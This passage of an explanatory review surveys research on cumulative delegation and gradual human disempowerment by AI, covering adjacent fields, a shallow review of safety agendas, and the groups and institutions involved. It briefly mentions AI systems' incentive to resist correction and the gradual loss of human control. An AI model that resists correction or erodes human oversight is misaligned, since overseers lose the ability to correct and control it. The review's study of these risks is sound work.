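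The research may only seem scarce because most of it goes by other names. In the list of risks that Saeri and colleagues used, "loss of human agency" comes under human–computer interaction. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in it, slightly more than the 125 who claimed expertise in AI systems that pursue their own goals. If these people publish mainly outside AI safety, a review of that field will miss much of their work.

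Researchers sometimes place their own work outside technical AI safety. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), someone working on collective intelligence described their work as "not really 'technical AI safety'", although it was aimed directly at problems the field recognises, including the risk that somebody else might deploy an unsafe superintelligence first.

The field's list of problems may encourage this neglect of cumulative delegation. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research agendas to core problems based on a list from August 2023. It counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address AI systems' incentive to resist correction. Both problems can arise with a single system.

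Three older fields supply much of the relevant knowledge, but each leaves out part of the problem.

| Field | What it covers | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors | Whether an official notices the software's mistakes and can take over | Why the office cut its staff, and whether other agencies could lend theirs |
| Social choice | How an appeals board's rules turn votes into a decision | The influence of officials who have no vote but can refuse to carry out an order |
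| Human–computer interaction | How the design of a screen affects an official's trust and attention | What happens to claimants who never see the screen, and how many products combine |

The rival reading is therefore right that parts of the problem have already been studied. Bainbridge described the problem of supervising automation in 1983, and Arrow's work on group decisions is older. Researchers who read only the AI safety literature would waste time rediscovering both.

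Existing research is less convincing about how the parts of cumulative delegation combine. Suppose reviewers at three agencies get tired and stop reading files. A human-factors researcher can measure the fatigue at each agency. But to learn whether the public could still block an unfair rule, researchers have to connect that fatigue to the number of people whose refusal would matter, and then to the contractors who profit from cutting that number. A study by He and colleagues connected some of these steps at one software company, where output rose faster than human review. Research on cumulative delegation most needs studies that follow the whole chain across several institutions, but these are much rarer.

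### Who is working on it

The group that started the discussion in January 2025 is still central to it. The group's work includes Kulveit's theory of agents made of agents, Duvenaud's historical language model, and Douglas's research on using AI to improve how societies govern themselves. Their co-author Deger, who heads the forecasting site Metaculus, is helping to build the Gradual Disempowerment Index.

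Several institutions outside that group have since taken up parts of the problem, including RAND with its agency audits, ARIA with its programme thesis on AI agents that negotiate for people, and NIST with its principles for agent identity.

It is harder to show that the research itself has grown. The shallow review added its "Multi-agent first" heading, with six agendas and 62 outputs, in 2025. But the whole list grew from about 300 links to about 800 that year, partly because the organisers searched harder, so the new heading doesn't prove that this area grew faster than the rest. In May 2025, Douglas promised to comment on the first ten one-page research plans sent to him. According to a later note on his post, he had received seven, which is a small sign of demand.
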